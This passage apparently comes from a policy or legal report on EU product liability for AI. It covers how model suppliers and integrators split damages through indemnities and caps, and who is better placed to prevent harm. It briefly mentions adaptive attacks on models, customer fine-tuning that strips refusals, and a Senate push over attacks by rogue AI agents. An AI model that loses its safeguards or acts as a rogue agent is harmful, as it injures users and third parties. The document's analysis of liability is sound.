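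Listing such weaknesses in the manual does not fully solve the problem. Under the directive, a court considers the instructions when it assesses a product, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A clear list of conditions is more useful as evidence that the integrator's design was to blame.

### How contracts move the cost

Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Companies can still agree on who bears the cost in the end. Two common methods are an *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover another company's losses, and a cap on what a supplier has to pay.

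Suppose the model in the heater example was also defective, and a court divides the €200,000 between the integrator and the model's supplier 60 to 40. If the integrator has paid the user in full, it can normally reclaim €80,000 from the supplier. But if its contract with the supplier caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, €12,000, and the cap is valid under national law, the integrator bears the remaining €188,000.

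The user could instead claim the full €200,000 from the model's supplier, because the cap does not bind the user. The supplier would then try to recover €188,000 from the integrator. If the integrator is bankrupt, the supplier may get little of it back. In Florida the user would carry more of this risk, because the supplier would generally owe only its own 40%.

Character.AI, once worth more than a billion dollars, entered bankruptcy nine months after agreeing to settle Garcia's case, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. An indemnity from a company in that position may be worth very little, and an injured person has a strong reason to look for a richer supplier to sue.

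Under a special rule in the directive, an integrator can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from a small software company that supplied a component, even if the component was defective. Small broadly means fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. These suppliers will probably ask for this term, and an integrator that accepts it should price in the risk or insure against it.

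Contracts can also settle who must keep the evidence. An integrator would want advance notice of updates, the right to retrieve logs after an incident, and access to the old model version for replays. A classifier's supplier would want written confirmation that the harness provides every input the classifier needs. Without such records, either company might be unable to prove that it is entitled to reclaim money.

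### Who is better placed to prevent the harm?

An influential idea in law and economics is that whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. People disagree about whether that is usually the model's supplier or the integrator.

Model suppliers can change how a model is trained, and one improvement protects every customer. They can also see misuse across many accounts. Integrators often do not know which filters the supplier runs or when they change. A small company cannot afford to run thousands of adaptive attacks on a model that a large company has already tested.

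However, integrators decide what the model can read and do. The same model can be far easier to attack in one harness than in another, and ordinary fine-tuning by a customer can remove most of its refusals. In the heater example, the integrator could have prevented nearly all the bad outcomes by passing on a description it already had, whereas the model's supplier would have had to anticipate every device a customer might connect.

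The integrator seems better placed to prevent failures that depend on documents, permissions or connections between components, while the supplier seems better placed to prevent failures that the same model causes in many products. A rule that always held one of them liable would weaken the other's reason to take care. Joint liability avoids this, but it can make a careful supplier pay a bankrupt integrator's share of the damages if the supplier's component had a lesser defect.

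There is also a dispute about whether strict liability is right for AI at all. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that courts cannot weigh all its consequences and that it could discourage systems that do more good than harm. The alternative, *negligence*, requires proof that a company was careless. That would protect careful companies better, but an injured person would have to find out which company was careless, usually with less access to the system than any company involved.

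Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026, US senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.
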